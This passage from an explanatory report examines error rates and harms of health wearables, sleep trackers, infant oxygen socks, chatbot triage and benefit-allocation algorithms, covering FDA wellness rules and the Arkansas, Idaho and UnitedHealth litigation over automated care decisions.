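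The effect is much stronger for rare conditions. Apple's submission compares the watch with Viz HCM, hospital software that screens for a heart muscle disease affecting about 2 in 1,000 people. The software's specificity is 99.1%, far better than the watch's. Among 10,000 people, 20 would have the disease. The software would flag about 14 of them, along with about 90 of the 9,980 people who don't have it, so only about one alert in seven would be correct. For half to be correct, the specificity would have to be nearly 99.9%.

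A clinician who gets a false alert from Viz HCM can order another test, but someone who gets one from a watch may be alone at home and not know that false alerts are common.

The table uses the same accuracy figures for every age, but in Apple's trial the watch caught a smaller share of cases in people under 60 and gave them fewer false alerts. The chance that an alert is correct is therefore probably somewhat higher than 47% for a young user and somewhat lower than 81% for an older one.

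False alerts also accumulate over time. Apple followed some users for two years and evaluated them in six separate 30-day periods. Long-term specificity was 86.4%, which implies that about 14% of people without hypertension got at least one false alert, mostly in the first month.

For older users, the greater danger may be getting no alert. Among people aged 60 and over who get no alert, 34% have hypertension. One concern raised in the American analysis is that such people will feel reassured and skip a proper test with a cuff.

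### Anxiety and extra medical care

The best-studied alerts are for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. It often comes and goes, and many people don't feel it, so a device worn all day is more likely to detect it than an occasional visit to a doctor.

In *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, researchers gave Apple Watches to 6,765 adults and followed up 86 who reported an irregular-rhythm notification. Of the 76 they questioned, 32 (42%) said it made them anxious. Of the 59 who then sent in a recording from the watch, 52 had a normal rhythm, and the follow-up led to only five diagnoses of atrial fibrillation. Some of the other alerts may have been correct, since an episode can end before anyone records it.

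People who have already had a stroke have more reason to take an alert seriously. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* (Tran, Filippaios and colleagues, 2023) analysed a trial in which 85 stroke survivors spent 14 days wearing a medical-grade patch and a Samsung watch that ran a research app. The watch alerted 15 people to possible atrial fibrillation, but the patch found none in ten of them. Those ten received 35 false alerts, 13 of which went to one person.

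The false alerts had no significant effect on anxiety. But people who got them rated their physical health 7.5 points lower, relative to people who got no alert, and felt less confident about managing their symptoms. The decline in these ratings was 14 points for those with more than two false alerts and negligible for those with one or two.

Only five people had more than two false alerts, and the researchers did not adjust for other differences between participants. Other heart rhythm disturbances set off 11 of the 35 false alerts, so some people may have felt worse because of their hearts rather than the watch. Noisy signals caused most of the rest. When the researchers reprocessed the recordings with a better algorithm, false alerts fell from 35 to 6, which suggests that makers can prevent many of them.

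*Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (2024) studied 172 people already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, 83 of whom used a wearable. The users were more preoccupied with their symptoms and more worried about their treatment than the non-users. One in five users felt anxious and always contacted a doctor after an irregular-rhythm alert. Over nine months, users had more heart tests and more ablations, procedures that destroy small areas of heart tissue to stop the faulty rhythm.

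UNC Health's press release, *Wearable Devices Can Increase Health Anxiety. Could They Adversely Affect Health?* (2024), presents wearables as the cause of the anxiety. The study can't establish this, because anxious patients may be more likely to buy a watch. The researchers matched users with similar non-users, but only on characteristics they had measured.

A much larger comparison has the same weakness. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* followed 16,320 patients with atrial fibrillation for 90 days and found that wearable users received more care than non-users, particularly ablations, but had similar pulse rates. The extra care may still have helped, since an ablation can relieve symptoms without changing a patient's average pulse.

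Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *An Apple (Watch) a Day* describes one severe case, reported in 2020, in which notifications led a patient to make repeated, unnecessary visits to emergency rooms and clinics. Other patients find these devices comforting. In interviews for *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, normal results made people feel safe, while abnormal ones made them anxious. Participants in *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making* valued being alerted to episodes they would not otherwise have noticed.

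### What early detection achieves

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from the Dutch randomised trial EQUAL. In *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026), researchers assigned 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke to six months with an Apple Watch or to standard care. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 21 people in the watch group (9.6%) and five in the standard-care group (2.3%). According to the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026), 12 of the 21 had no symptoms, so they would probably have been diagnosed later without the watch.

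Emergency department visits were no more common in the watch group (5.9%) than in the standard-care group (8.3%). But a medical team reviewed every recording within 24 hours, a service that most people who buy a watch don't get. The trial is therefore better evidence for a monitoring service that uses watches than for the watch alone.

Finding more atrial fibrillation is useful only if treatment then prevents strokes. EQUAL was too small to test this; 0.9% of each group had a major cardiovascular event. GUARD-AF, an American trial of nearly 12,000 people aged 70 or over, used a 14-day patch instead of a watch. Doctors found atrial fibrillation in 5% of the patch group and 3.3% of the comparison group, and more people in the patch group started taking blood thinners. Yet 0.7% of the patch group and 0.6% of the comparison group went to hospital with a stroke, according to the American College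 of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025).

GUARD-AF could have missed a modest benefit because the pandemic cut the trial short and strokes were rare in both groups. A larger American trial, Heartline, enrolled 34,244 people aged 65 or over and assigned three-quarters of them to a watch, according to *The Heartline Experience*. It should provide better evidence on whether the watches improve health.

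### Sleep scores that disturb sleep

Sleep trackers give a score and rarely warn of a specific disease, but some people come to treat the score as a test result. *Orthosomnia* (2017), a report on patients at a sleep clinic, introduced that word for the perfectionist pursuit of ideal sleep. The patients had used their trackers to diagnose themselves with sleep problems, and they often trusted the tracker data more than the results of proper sleep tests. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* notes that the report covered only three people.

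Suppose a man's sleep tracker shows a score of 62, and he goes to bed at nine the next evening to improve it. He isn't tired, so he lies awake, checks the time and worries about tomorrow's score. The tracker records a restless night, and his score drops to 55. Pham (2026) argues in *Orthosomnia* that this happens because falling asleep is partly automatic, so monitoring it and trying harder can get in the way. Orthosomnia is not an established medical diagnosis.

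Surveys suggest that most users don't have this problem. Berge, Lundekvam and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep in the age of technology*, surveyed 1,002 Norwegian adults, 461 of whom had used a sleep app, usually on a smartwatch. Adding up the answers from men and women gives these results:

- 220 users (48%) had learned a lot about their sleep.
- 76 (16%) had become more worried about it.
- 61 (13%) thought the app had improved their sleep.
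- 12 (3%) thought it had made their sleep worse.

The app therefore worried slightly more people than it helped to sleep, though very few users said it made their sleep worse. Younger adults were the most affected, with 23.5% of users aged 18 to 35 becoming more worried, compared with about 5% of those over 65. This doesn't match the usual list of vulnerable groups, which includes older people but not healthy young adults.

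People with insomnia reported more negative effects from sleep apps, averaging 11.6 on a scale from 5 to 25, compared with 10.2 for other users. *The use and subjective experience of sleep apps* found the same pattern in young adults. The difference is modest, and people who sleep badly may blame the app for worries they already had. Only about a fifth of those invited to the Norwegian survey took part, and nobody measured their sleep. Still, people with insomnia have a strong reason to buy a sleep tracker, so makers should expect many of their customers to be the people trackers suit least.

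### The Owlet sock

The Owlet Smart Sock wraps around a baby's foot, measures heart rate and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm if the readings leave a set range. The baby can't describe symptoms or take the sock off. The parents are vulnerable too, because they are short of sleep and afraid that their baby might stop breathing at night.

A false alarm from a sock monitor can lead to a frightening trip to hospital and tests the baby doesn't need, while a missed drop in oxygen can leave parents asleep when they should be seeking help. Dangerous drops in oxygen are rare in healthy babies, so most alarms could be false even if the monitor were quite accurate. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents not to rely on home monitors to reduce the risk of sudden infant death.

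In 2018 researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia tested two infant monitors, the Owlet and the Baby Vida, against a hospital monitor on 30 hospital patients in their first months of life. The Owlet detected low oxygen inconsistently, and the Baby Vida never detected it. Both were on sale to the public without FDA authorisation.

Owlet maintained for five years that its baby-monitoring sock was not a medical device, according to Citeline's *FDA Warning Letter Prompts Company To Stop Selling Baby-Monitoring Device*. The FDA disagreed in a letter of 1 October 2021, which it corrected four days later (FDA's *Owlet Baby Care, Inc* (2021)). It said that a product with oxygen and pulse readings and alarms is intended to identify medical conditions, and that Owlet was selling it without authorisation, according to the summary in Global Key Solutions' *FDA WARNING_LETTER*. Owlet (2021)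 replied that third-party studies had shown the sock to be safe and that more than a million babies had used it.

Owlet stopped selling the socks that November (Kindelan, 2021, *Owlet stops selling baby-monitoring smart socks after FDA warning*). It soon began selling the Dream Sock as a sleep tracker, without the oxygen and heart-rate alarms. In 2023 the FDA cleared a prescription version, BabySat, and in November of that year it authorised the Dream Sock to display the readings and sound alarms for healthy babies aged 1 to 18 months. The agency closed the warning letter in June 2024 (FDA, 2024, *Owlet Baby Care, Inc*).

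The legal violation was selling the sock without authorisation and did not involve injury to a baby. The flag was therefore correct about the type of product, but it came after a million babies had worn the sock. It also achieved something a ban would not have, because parents can now buy a similar product whose accuracy the FDA has reviewed, though that review doesn't establish that the sock saves lives.

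### Errors that affect some groups more

Dark skin contains more melanin, which absorbs some of the light an oxygen sensor uses. In 2020 doctors at the University of Michigan compared fingertip oxygen readings with blood tests in hospital patients. When the sensor gave a reassuring reading of 92% to 96%, the true level was dangerously low, below 88%, in 11.7% of tests on Black patients and 3.6% of tests on White patients.

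Those were hospital sensors, so the figures don't apply directly to watches and rings. But wearables use the same principle, often in a worse position on the body. A maker that sells oxygen readings for wellness also doesn't have to submit results by skin tone to the FDA before sale.

Apple did submit them for the hypertension notice. Its sensitivity was 1.11 times as high for people with light to medium skin as for people with dark skin, after adjustment for factors such as age and weight. The confidence interval ran from 0.84 to 1.47, so the trial is compatible with no difference and with a substantial disadvantage for people with dark skin. Apple concludes in its summary that there was no clinically meaningful difference, but the trial was too small to rule one out.

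Even if a watch detects hypertension equally accurately in every group, the consequences can differ. Hypertension is more common among Black Americans, so getting no alert is less reassuring for them. University of Utah Health reports that 26% of Black adults who get no alert would still have hypertension, compared with 17% of Hispanic adults.

Disability can also affect measurement. Tran and colleagues point out that tremors may make wrist-based detection of atrial fibrillation less accurate. They also note that the older people most at risk of the condition often have other irregular rhythms that can trigger a false alert.

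Step counters may mismeasure wheelchair users' activity because they detect the movement patterns of walking, and pushing a wheelchair produces different ones. A woman who wheels herself five kilometres to work could get a message that she has hardly moved. Apple added a setting in 2016 that counts pushes instead of steps and replaces the reminder to stand. On a tracker without such a setting, she can ignore the message, but the low count could reduce her insurance discount if her insurer bases it on steps.

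In this example, her disability makes her vulnerable only because the designers assumed everyone walks. A reviewer would learn much more from asking for the error rate among wheelchair users than from asking whether disabled people use the product.

### Medical device or wellness product

Whether anyone outside the company checks these error rates depends largely on how the law classifies the product. Wellness products are sold for general health or fitness, not as medical devices. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that in the United States, software is not legally a medical device if it is intended only to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA generally chooses not to enforce its device rules for low-risk wellness hardware.

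A maker can lose this exemption because of how it describes its product. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a fitness wristband with a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. The agency cited the feature's daily blood pressure estimates and WHOOP's description of the insights as "medical grade", according to National Law Review.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its general wellness guidance. Non-invasive wearables that estimate blood pressure, oxygen, glucose or heart rate variability can now qualify as wellness products, according to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026). The maker must present the results for wellness use only, and the product must not pose a safety risk, substitute for an authorised device or guide medical treatment. Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* describes the change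 as a step back from the agency's position on WHOOP.

The invented messages below could all come from the same sensor:

| Message or claim | Likely status in the US | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Your sleep score is 82" | Wellness product | Concerns general habits |
| "Estimated blood pressure 124/79. Alcohol can raise it." | Probably a wellness product since January 2026 | A non-invasive estimate with lifestyle advice |
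| "Medical-grade blood pressure on your wrist" | Probably a medical device | Suggests that it can replace an authorised device |
| "You may have hypertension. See your doctor." | Medical device | Names a disease and prompts medical action |

Apple's notice shows no blood pressure figure, but it is a medical device, so anyone can look up how often it is wrong. A wristband that displays a precise figure can avoid FDA review if its maker describes the figure carefully enough. Many users would reasonably assume that the product with the number has had the stricter test.

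Supporters of the lighter rules argue that a full review of every heart-rate graph would delay cheap and mostly harmless products. This argument is convincing for step counts but less so for blood pressure, because someone who sees a normal reading such as 118/76 every morning may stop taking their tablets, even if the small print says the device is only for wellness.

EU medical device law also relies on the maker's intended purpose, and it excludes software meant for lifestyle and well-being. Software that informs a diagnosis usually needs an outside assessment. The AI Act's regulated-product route applies only to products that need such an assessment, so a watch that warns of atrial fibrillation could be high-risk under the Act while a sleep tracker is not. Most of these products would also need a data protection assessment, but none of the nine criteria for requiring one covers how often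 alerts are false.

Britain's rules also depend on a product's intended purpose. In September 2026 an independent commission recommended that the medical device regulator, the MHRA, authorise new medical AI in stages and monitor it throughout its use, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It also recommended letting the public search for safety incidents involving a particular product. These recommendations concern medical devices, so a company could still avoid the new duties by selling its product as a wellness product.

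### Complaints nobody has to report

A man with chest pain might look at his watch, see a normal reading, stay at home and have a heart attack. If the watch feature is a medical device and may have contributed to the harm, the American manufacturer must investigate and report the case to the FDA. The agency reminded Apple of this duty when it cleared the watch's hypertension notification feature. A fault that is hard to establish from one report can become clear from twenty similar ones.

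The FDA also checks how companies handle complaints. In June 2026 it sent a warning letter to Happiest Baby, which makes a motorised bassinet called the SNOO. *Small Sleep Sacks, Big Compliance Lessons* (Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA objected, among other things, to the company bundling several complaints together. A regulator that receives one report instead of ten can't see how often something went wrong.

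If the man's watch feature is a wellness product, these duties don't apply. His family can complain to the company, which may apologise and refund the price. American consumer law still requires makers to report defects that could cause serious injury, such as a battery that burns the wearer's wrist. But a misleading reading is much harder to recognise as such a defect.

A low number of recorded injuries from wellness wearables is therefore weak evidence that they are safe. Comparing products by their recorded incidents is also unfair, because a carefully regulated device may have a long public list of incidents while a worse wellness product has none.

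### Chatbots that give health advice

Chatbots raise the same classification question, but they can respond to almost any symptom. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. The first independent safety evaluation of the service appeared the next month, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the chatbot 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. They compared its advice on how urgently to seek care with the judgement of three doctors. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies and too much in 65% of the non-urgent cases. It did well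 on cases of intermediate urgency.

The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. It did worse on diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and on breathing problems that were about to become critical. In some of these cases it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

epocrates' *ChatGPT under‑triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the odds of the chatbot giving less urgent advice were 11.7 times higher when descriptions played down the symptoms. If the chance of such advice were otherwise 10%, it would rise to about 57%. People who don't like to make a fuss, or whose relatives tell them it's nothing, are therefore at more risk than people who describe their symptoms bluntly. Race and gender had no significant effect in the test, so a reviewer who looked only at demographic groups would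 have missed the most important vulnerability.

The cases were deliberately difficult, so the 52% is not an estimate of how many real emergencies the chatbot misjudges. The study tested the version available in early 2026, and newer models may do better. It used written cases, so it reveals little about how a chatbot would interpret months of heart-rate data from a watch. Such data could help a chatbot detect a decline the user has not mentioned, but the chatbot could also repeat the sensor's false alarms with unwarranted confidence.

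Users also introduce errors. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the decisive test is how these systems perform in real situations, where clinicians still do better. In a randomised study of older models, published in 2026 by Andrew Bean and colleagues, chatbots working alone from a written scenario identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Members of the public using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people without them. Users left out important details and didn't always recognise the right answer among the suggestions.

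American regulators don't plan to police most of this. When the FDA published its January guidance, Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said of services such as ChatGPT and Google that "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive (2026)). He argued that the agency should guard against major safety concerns but not shut a product down over one inaccurate result. Advising someone with diabetic ketoacidosis to wait a day seems to be a major safety concern. But if the FDA treats the chatbot as a source of information rather than a medical device, the device rules don't require its maker to report the case of a patient who followed that advice.

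## Algorithms that decide how much care disabled and older people receive

The invented care program in the examples so far closely resembles a real one in Arkansas. In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm instead of nurses to decide how many hours of home care a disabled or older person should get. Almost half of the people on the program then lost hours, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022).

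The programme, ARChoices, is part of Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It pays for aides who help with washing, dressing and meals, so that people who would otherwise need a nursing home can stay at home.

### From 280 questions to a weekly number

Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented people who lost hours of care, explains the system in its guide *ARChoices*. A nurse visited each person and asked more than 280 questions. Until 2016, the nurse then decided how many hours the person would receive. After that, software sorted each person into one of 23 "Resource Utilization Groups", each with a fixed number of hours a week, and the nurse could not change the result.

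*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) reports that only about 60 of the items counted. The software scored them and used a kind of flowchart to assign each person to a group. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one of a handful of items meant losing dozens of hours of care a month.

The algorithm determined only how much care one group should get relative to another. State officials chose the actual hours, and they later admitted in court documents that they had lost the data behind their choice. They also lowered the limit for most people. The two earlier programmes had allowed up to about 48 and 56 hours a week. ARChoices allowed as many as 81 for people who met special criteria, such as needing a machine to help them breathe, but limited most people to fewer than 40, according to Davis (2018), in *Judge*. Someone's hours could therefore fall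 sharply even if their assessment answers were the same as the year before.

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands. An aide got her out of bed at eight, returned at lunchtime and came back in the evening to put her to bed. In 2016 a nurse reassessed her, typed in the answers and told her that her 56 hours of care a week would drop to 32, a loss of almost three and a half hours a day. Her condition had not improved, and the nurse could not explain the number.

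By May 2016 the algorithm had lowered the hours of 47% of the people assessed, raised those of 43% and left 10% unchanged. The state argued that nurses' decisions had been arbitrary and open to favouritism, and some of the people who gained hours may have had too little help before. But the state produced no figures on the size of the changes. Most of the roughly 100 people who went to Legal Aid had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. This suggests that the most severely disabled people lost the most, although people with large cuts also had the most reason to call a lawyer.

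### What came out in court

Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman whose hours the state's software had cut from 46 to 35, sued in federal court. At the trial in October 2016, her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Brant Fries to work out her group from her answers. Fries was the president of InterRAI, the research network that had designed the algorithm. His result differed from the software's. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and said the state would restore her hours.

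The litigation exposed two faults. The state's software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored problems caused by diabetes. In a report to the state, Fries estimated that this had left about 19% of beneficiaries worse off. He denied that it was an error, since New York used the same version, but wrote that the other version was a slightly better match for Arkansas. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The vendor's president called this "an error on our part".

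Similar faults have occurred outside Arkansas. In the mid-2000s, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, according to research by the legal scholar Danielle Citron that Lecher cites.

In Arkansas, the director responsible for the programme and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of no one in the department who could explain it. When officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, some suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge the cut. To appeal on those grounds, people would have had to find a programming fault that the department itself had missed. Another official replied that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

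Fries thought the state had handled the change badly. He had advised it to let existing clients keep their hours or to adjust them gradually, and he favours giving staff some room to change the results. But he did not think people needed to understand the formula. "My washing machine isn't simple," he told Lecher. The comparison is weak, because the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, while Dobbs had no similar way to check whether 32 hours was correct.

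### How the Arkansas litigation ended

In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled that the state had given Jacobs inadequate notice, but rejected her claim that it had no ascertainable standards. The court ordered the state to explain cuts in plain terms, referring specifically to its method and the person's health. The state rewrote its notices and went back to using the algorithm.

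Seven other recipients then sued in state court, arguing that officials had not properly told the public about the algorithm before adopting it. They said that after the cuts they went without food, stayed in soiled clothes and faced a higher risk of falls. The Arkansas Supreme Court (2017) agreed that they had shown irreparable harm and upheld a temporary order protecting their hours. Such an order requires less proof than a full trial, but the ruling is much stronger evidence of injury than exists for most of the wearables and chatbots discussed earlier.

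In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted a proper rule. The state passed an emergency rule within days, and Griffen blocked that too. The state supreme court later overturned his finding that the department was in contempt. It dismissed the rest of the state's appeal in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), because the state had by then adopted a new rule and Griffen's court had lifted the ban.

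Arkansas could not easily go back to letting nurses set hours by their own judgement. CMS, the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency, had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool" to allocate hours, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. During the dispute, a CMS official told the state that nurses could not use their discretion to set hours, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports.

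In 2019 Arkansas introduced a different assessment, which also used an algorithm. It found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Three people on the programme sued because the state had reduced or ended their care before hearing their appeals. The state conceded that this was a mistake, but by then they had gone two or three months without services. In 2023 the state settled for $460,000 and agreed to improve the programme for all roughly 11,000 people on it, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023).

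Seven years of litigation produced clearer notices, a new rule and a better appeals process. In their main rulings, the courts addressed procedure and did not decide how many hours of care a person with Dobbs's needs should get.

### Idaho's budget formula

A federal court in Idaho examined the formula that the state's software used to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. For one woman, the formula started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments for her other needs. When a new version cut many budgets around 2011, some by as much as 42%, the state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret.

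People on the programme sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the state's notices were inadequate because they omitted the reasons budgets had fallen. Judge Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho then held, in a *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. This violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures before the government takes something away.

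The state had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It discarded many for obvious errors, including a $24 million budget for one person, and the software could use only 733, about a fifth. State staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of people too little, but they had never checked how many people actually had inadequate budgets. They also knew that they should recalculate the formula every year but had not. A manager said that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing the formula during the litigation.

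The appeals process could not make up for these faults. To get more money, a person had to show a need related to "health and safety", a term the state had not defined. A few points on the assessment could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but the state barred people from using the scoring booklet at their hearings because a publisher held the copyright. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. A manager admitted she knew of nothing the department did to ensure that people without a willing helper could appeal.

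Winmill ordered the state to plan how it would improve and regularly test the formula, define the standard, make the booklet available and find someone to help each person appeal. He said he was "not requiring perfection". He also declined to rule that every budget cut puts a disabled person at serious risk of having to enter an institution, because that risk depends on the person and what other help is available.

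Secrecy was an issue again when Idaho considered a replacement tool, because its publisher does not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho (2023), which represents the plaintiffs, a federal magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, would be unconstitutional.

### A forecast that can become a limit

Private insurers use software for similar decisions. Medicare is the American public insurance for older people and some disabled people, and about half of its members get it through a private Medicare Advantage plan. In 2020 UnitedHealth, the largest provider of these plans, bought naviHealth, whose program nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital.

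Suppose nH Predict forecasts 20 days of care for an 82-year-old woman who has broken her hip. Even if patients like her need 20 days on average, many will need longer, perhaps because they get an infection or live alone in a home with stairs. Staff can use the forecast to plan her return home without harming her, but it becomes a limit if the insurer stops paying on day 20 and she has to prove that she still can't walk to the bathroom.

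A manager can turn the forecast into a limit without ordering staff to obey it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast. For a single 20-day stay, that is less than five hours. If the goal applied to the average instead, staff could allow a long stay but would need shorter ones to balance it. An advocate for Medicare patients told STAT that the forecast "ends up being a hard-and-fast rule", in a passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

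In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict to deny care in violation of its own insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to help families and care providers plan, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the insurance plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Both accounts could be partly true, because staff could cite Medicare's criteria in every letter and still look for a reason to end each stay near the forecast date.

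The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority's staff, examined UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Between 2019 and 2022, the insurers refused requests for care after a hospital stay far more often than other requests, according to the American Hospital Association's *Senate report scrutinizes Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials* (2024). UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate rose each year while it was automating its process, according to Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024). The timing suggests that the software caused the refusals but does not establish it, because the company could also have tightened its criteria in those years.

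The lawsuit may provide better evidence. In February 2025 the judge let some of the claims proceed. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The court has since reset the timetable for deciding whether the case can go ahead as a class action, and gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to name their experts on that point. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. A trial is unlikely before the middle of 2027, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) gave the two sides until April 2027 to exchange evidence from trial experts.

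Many patients can't wait that long. Ross and Herman, who investigated nH Predict for STAT, quote an executive at a New York hospice hospital who said "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary". The hospital's patients have about three months to live, and their appeals can last two and a half years.

### What appeal rates can and can't show

Critics of such systems often cite the share of appealed refusals that an insurer or agency reverses. In an invented example, an insurer ends payment early for 1,000 patients, ten appeal and nine win. The reversal rate is 90%, but nobody has reviewed the other 990 decisions, so the insurer's overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.9%, if all of those were right, to 99.9%, if all were wrong. The insurer also has to extend payment for only nine of the 1,000 patients, so a high reversal rate may give it little reason to change.

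Idaho once let people ask a member of staff to reconsider the budget set by the state's formula, and 62% of the reconsidered budgets went up. If the formula had underfunded the same share of all 3,600 or so participants, about 2,230 people would have had too little. The state's own rough estimate, that 10% to 15% were underfunded, implies between 360 and 540 people. The 62% figure is almost certainly too high for the whole group, because people with plainly inadequate budgets were more likely to ask for reconsideration.

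A low success rate on appeal can be just as misleading. At one point in Arkansas, only nine of 196 people who appealed had won (less than 5%), most of them on procedural grounds with Legal Aid's help. Yet Fries estimated that the diabetes omission alone had left about 19% of beneficiaries worse off. Nobody had found the omission yet, so the people who lost could not have cited it in their appeals.

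To estimate the real error rate, an agency would have to draw a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody challenged, and have qualified people reassess each case without seeing the software's result.

### What human reviewers are able to change

When Arkansas clients asked about cuts to their care, the nurses told them, "It's not me; it's the computer," according to De Liban. This doesn't necessarily mean the nurses trusted the computer too much. They had met the clients and may have thought the results absurd, but they had no power to change them.

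Idaho allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Staff who could reconsider the formula's result raised most of the budgets they reviewed, but the state then abolished that step. Under the later process, a hearing officer could uphold the decision on a person's care plan or send it back, but could not change the budget. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Eppink, told Lecher that the officials hearing appeals thought they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula. The comparison is not controlled, because the two processes dealt with different cases, and nobody checked whether the raised budgets were correct. It still suggests that human review corrects very little unless the reviewer has the authority to change the result and enough information to see what is wrong with it.

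Even effective review helps only the person who asks for it. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that when one client wins an appeal, the algorithm stays the same and the next client has to start again. In Arkansas, an appeals officer who restored one person's hours would not have fixed the cerebral palsy code for hundreds of others.

### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

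Traditional Medicare, the part the government runs itself, began its own trial in January 2026. Under the WISeR model, doctors in six states must get approval before providing certain treatments, or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Private companies use AI to help review the requests. CMS, which runs the trial, pays them a percentage of the savings, according to DLA Piper (2026). CMS believes this won't encourage refusals, because it will monitor them and can cut a company's payment or remove it from the trial. This safeguard works only if CMS can detect wrongful refusals, and counting successful appeals would not be enough.

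CMS says licensed clinicians make the final decision on every refusal. The first figures from Texas suggest that they do more than sign off on the software's results. About 62% of requests there are approved on first submission, and the total rises to 84% after a doctor's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Doctors therefore approve about 58% of the requests that did not pass at first (22 of every 38). Some of these requests may have lacked a document, so the software was not necessarily wrong about them. The doctors do their reviews at the company that runs the programme in Texas, and nobody has published an independent check of the 16% of requests that remain unapproved.

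Slow reviews can also harm patients in severe pain, even when the company eventually approves the request. The companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but internal CMS records obtained by the digital rights group EFF show widespread delays, technical failures and inappropriate refusals. According to an April 2026 report from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, answers took 15 to 20 days on average at the University of Washington's hospitals, where almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections to relieve pain.

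KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* expected the trial to have a modest effect in its first year, because relatively few people use the treatments it covers. Outsiders can't easily judge the software. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reported that CMS and Humata, one of the companies, declined to explain how Humata's algorithm works or what financial terms the company had negotiated.

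### Australia's new disability plans

Australia is redesigning how its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) sets budgets, and the new process has much in common with the Arkansas system. An assessor will have a structured conversation with each person about their daily life and submit a report that the agency will use to calculate their total funding. Guardian Australia reported from an internal briefing that a computer program would generate people's plans from mid-2026, that staff would have no discretion to amend them, and that the change would significantly affect people's right to appeal.

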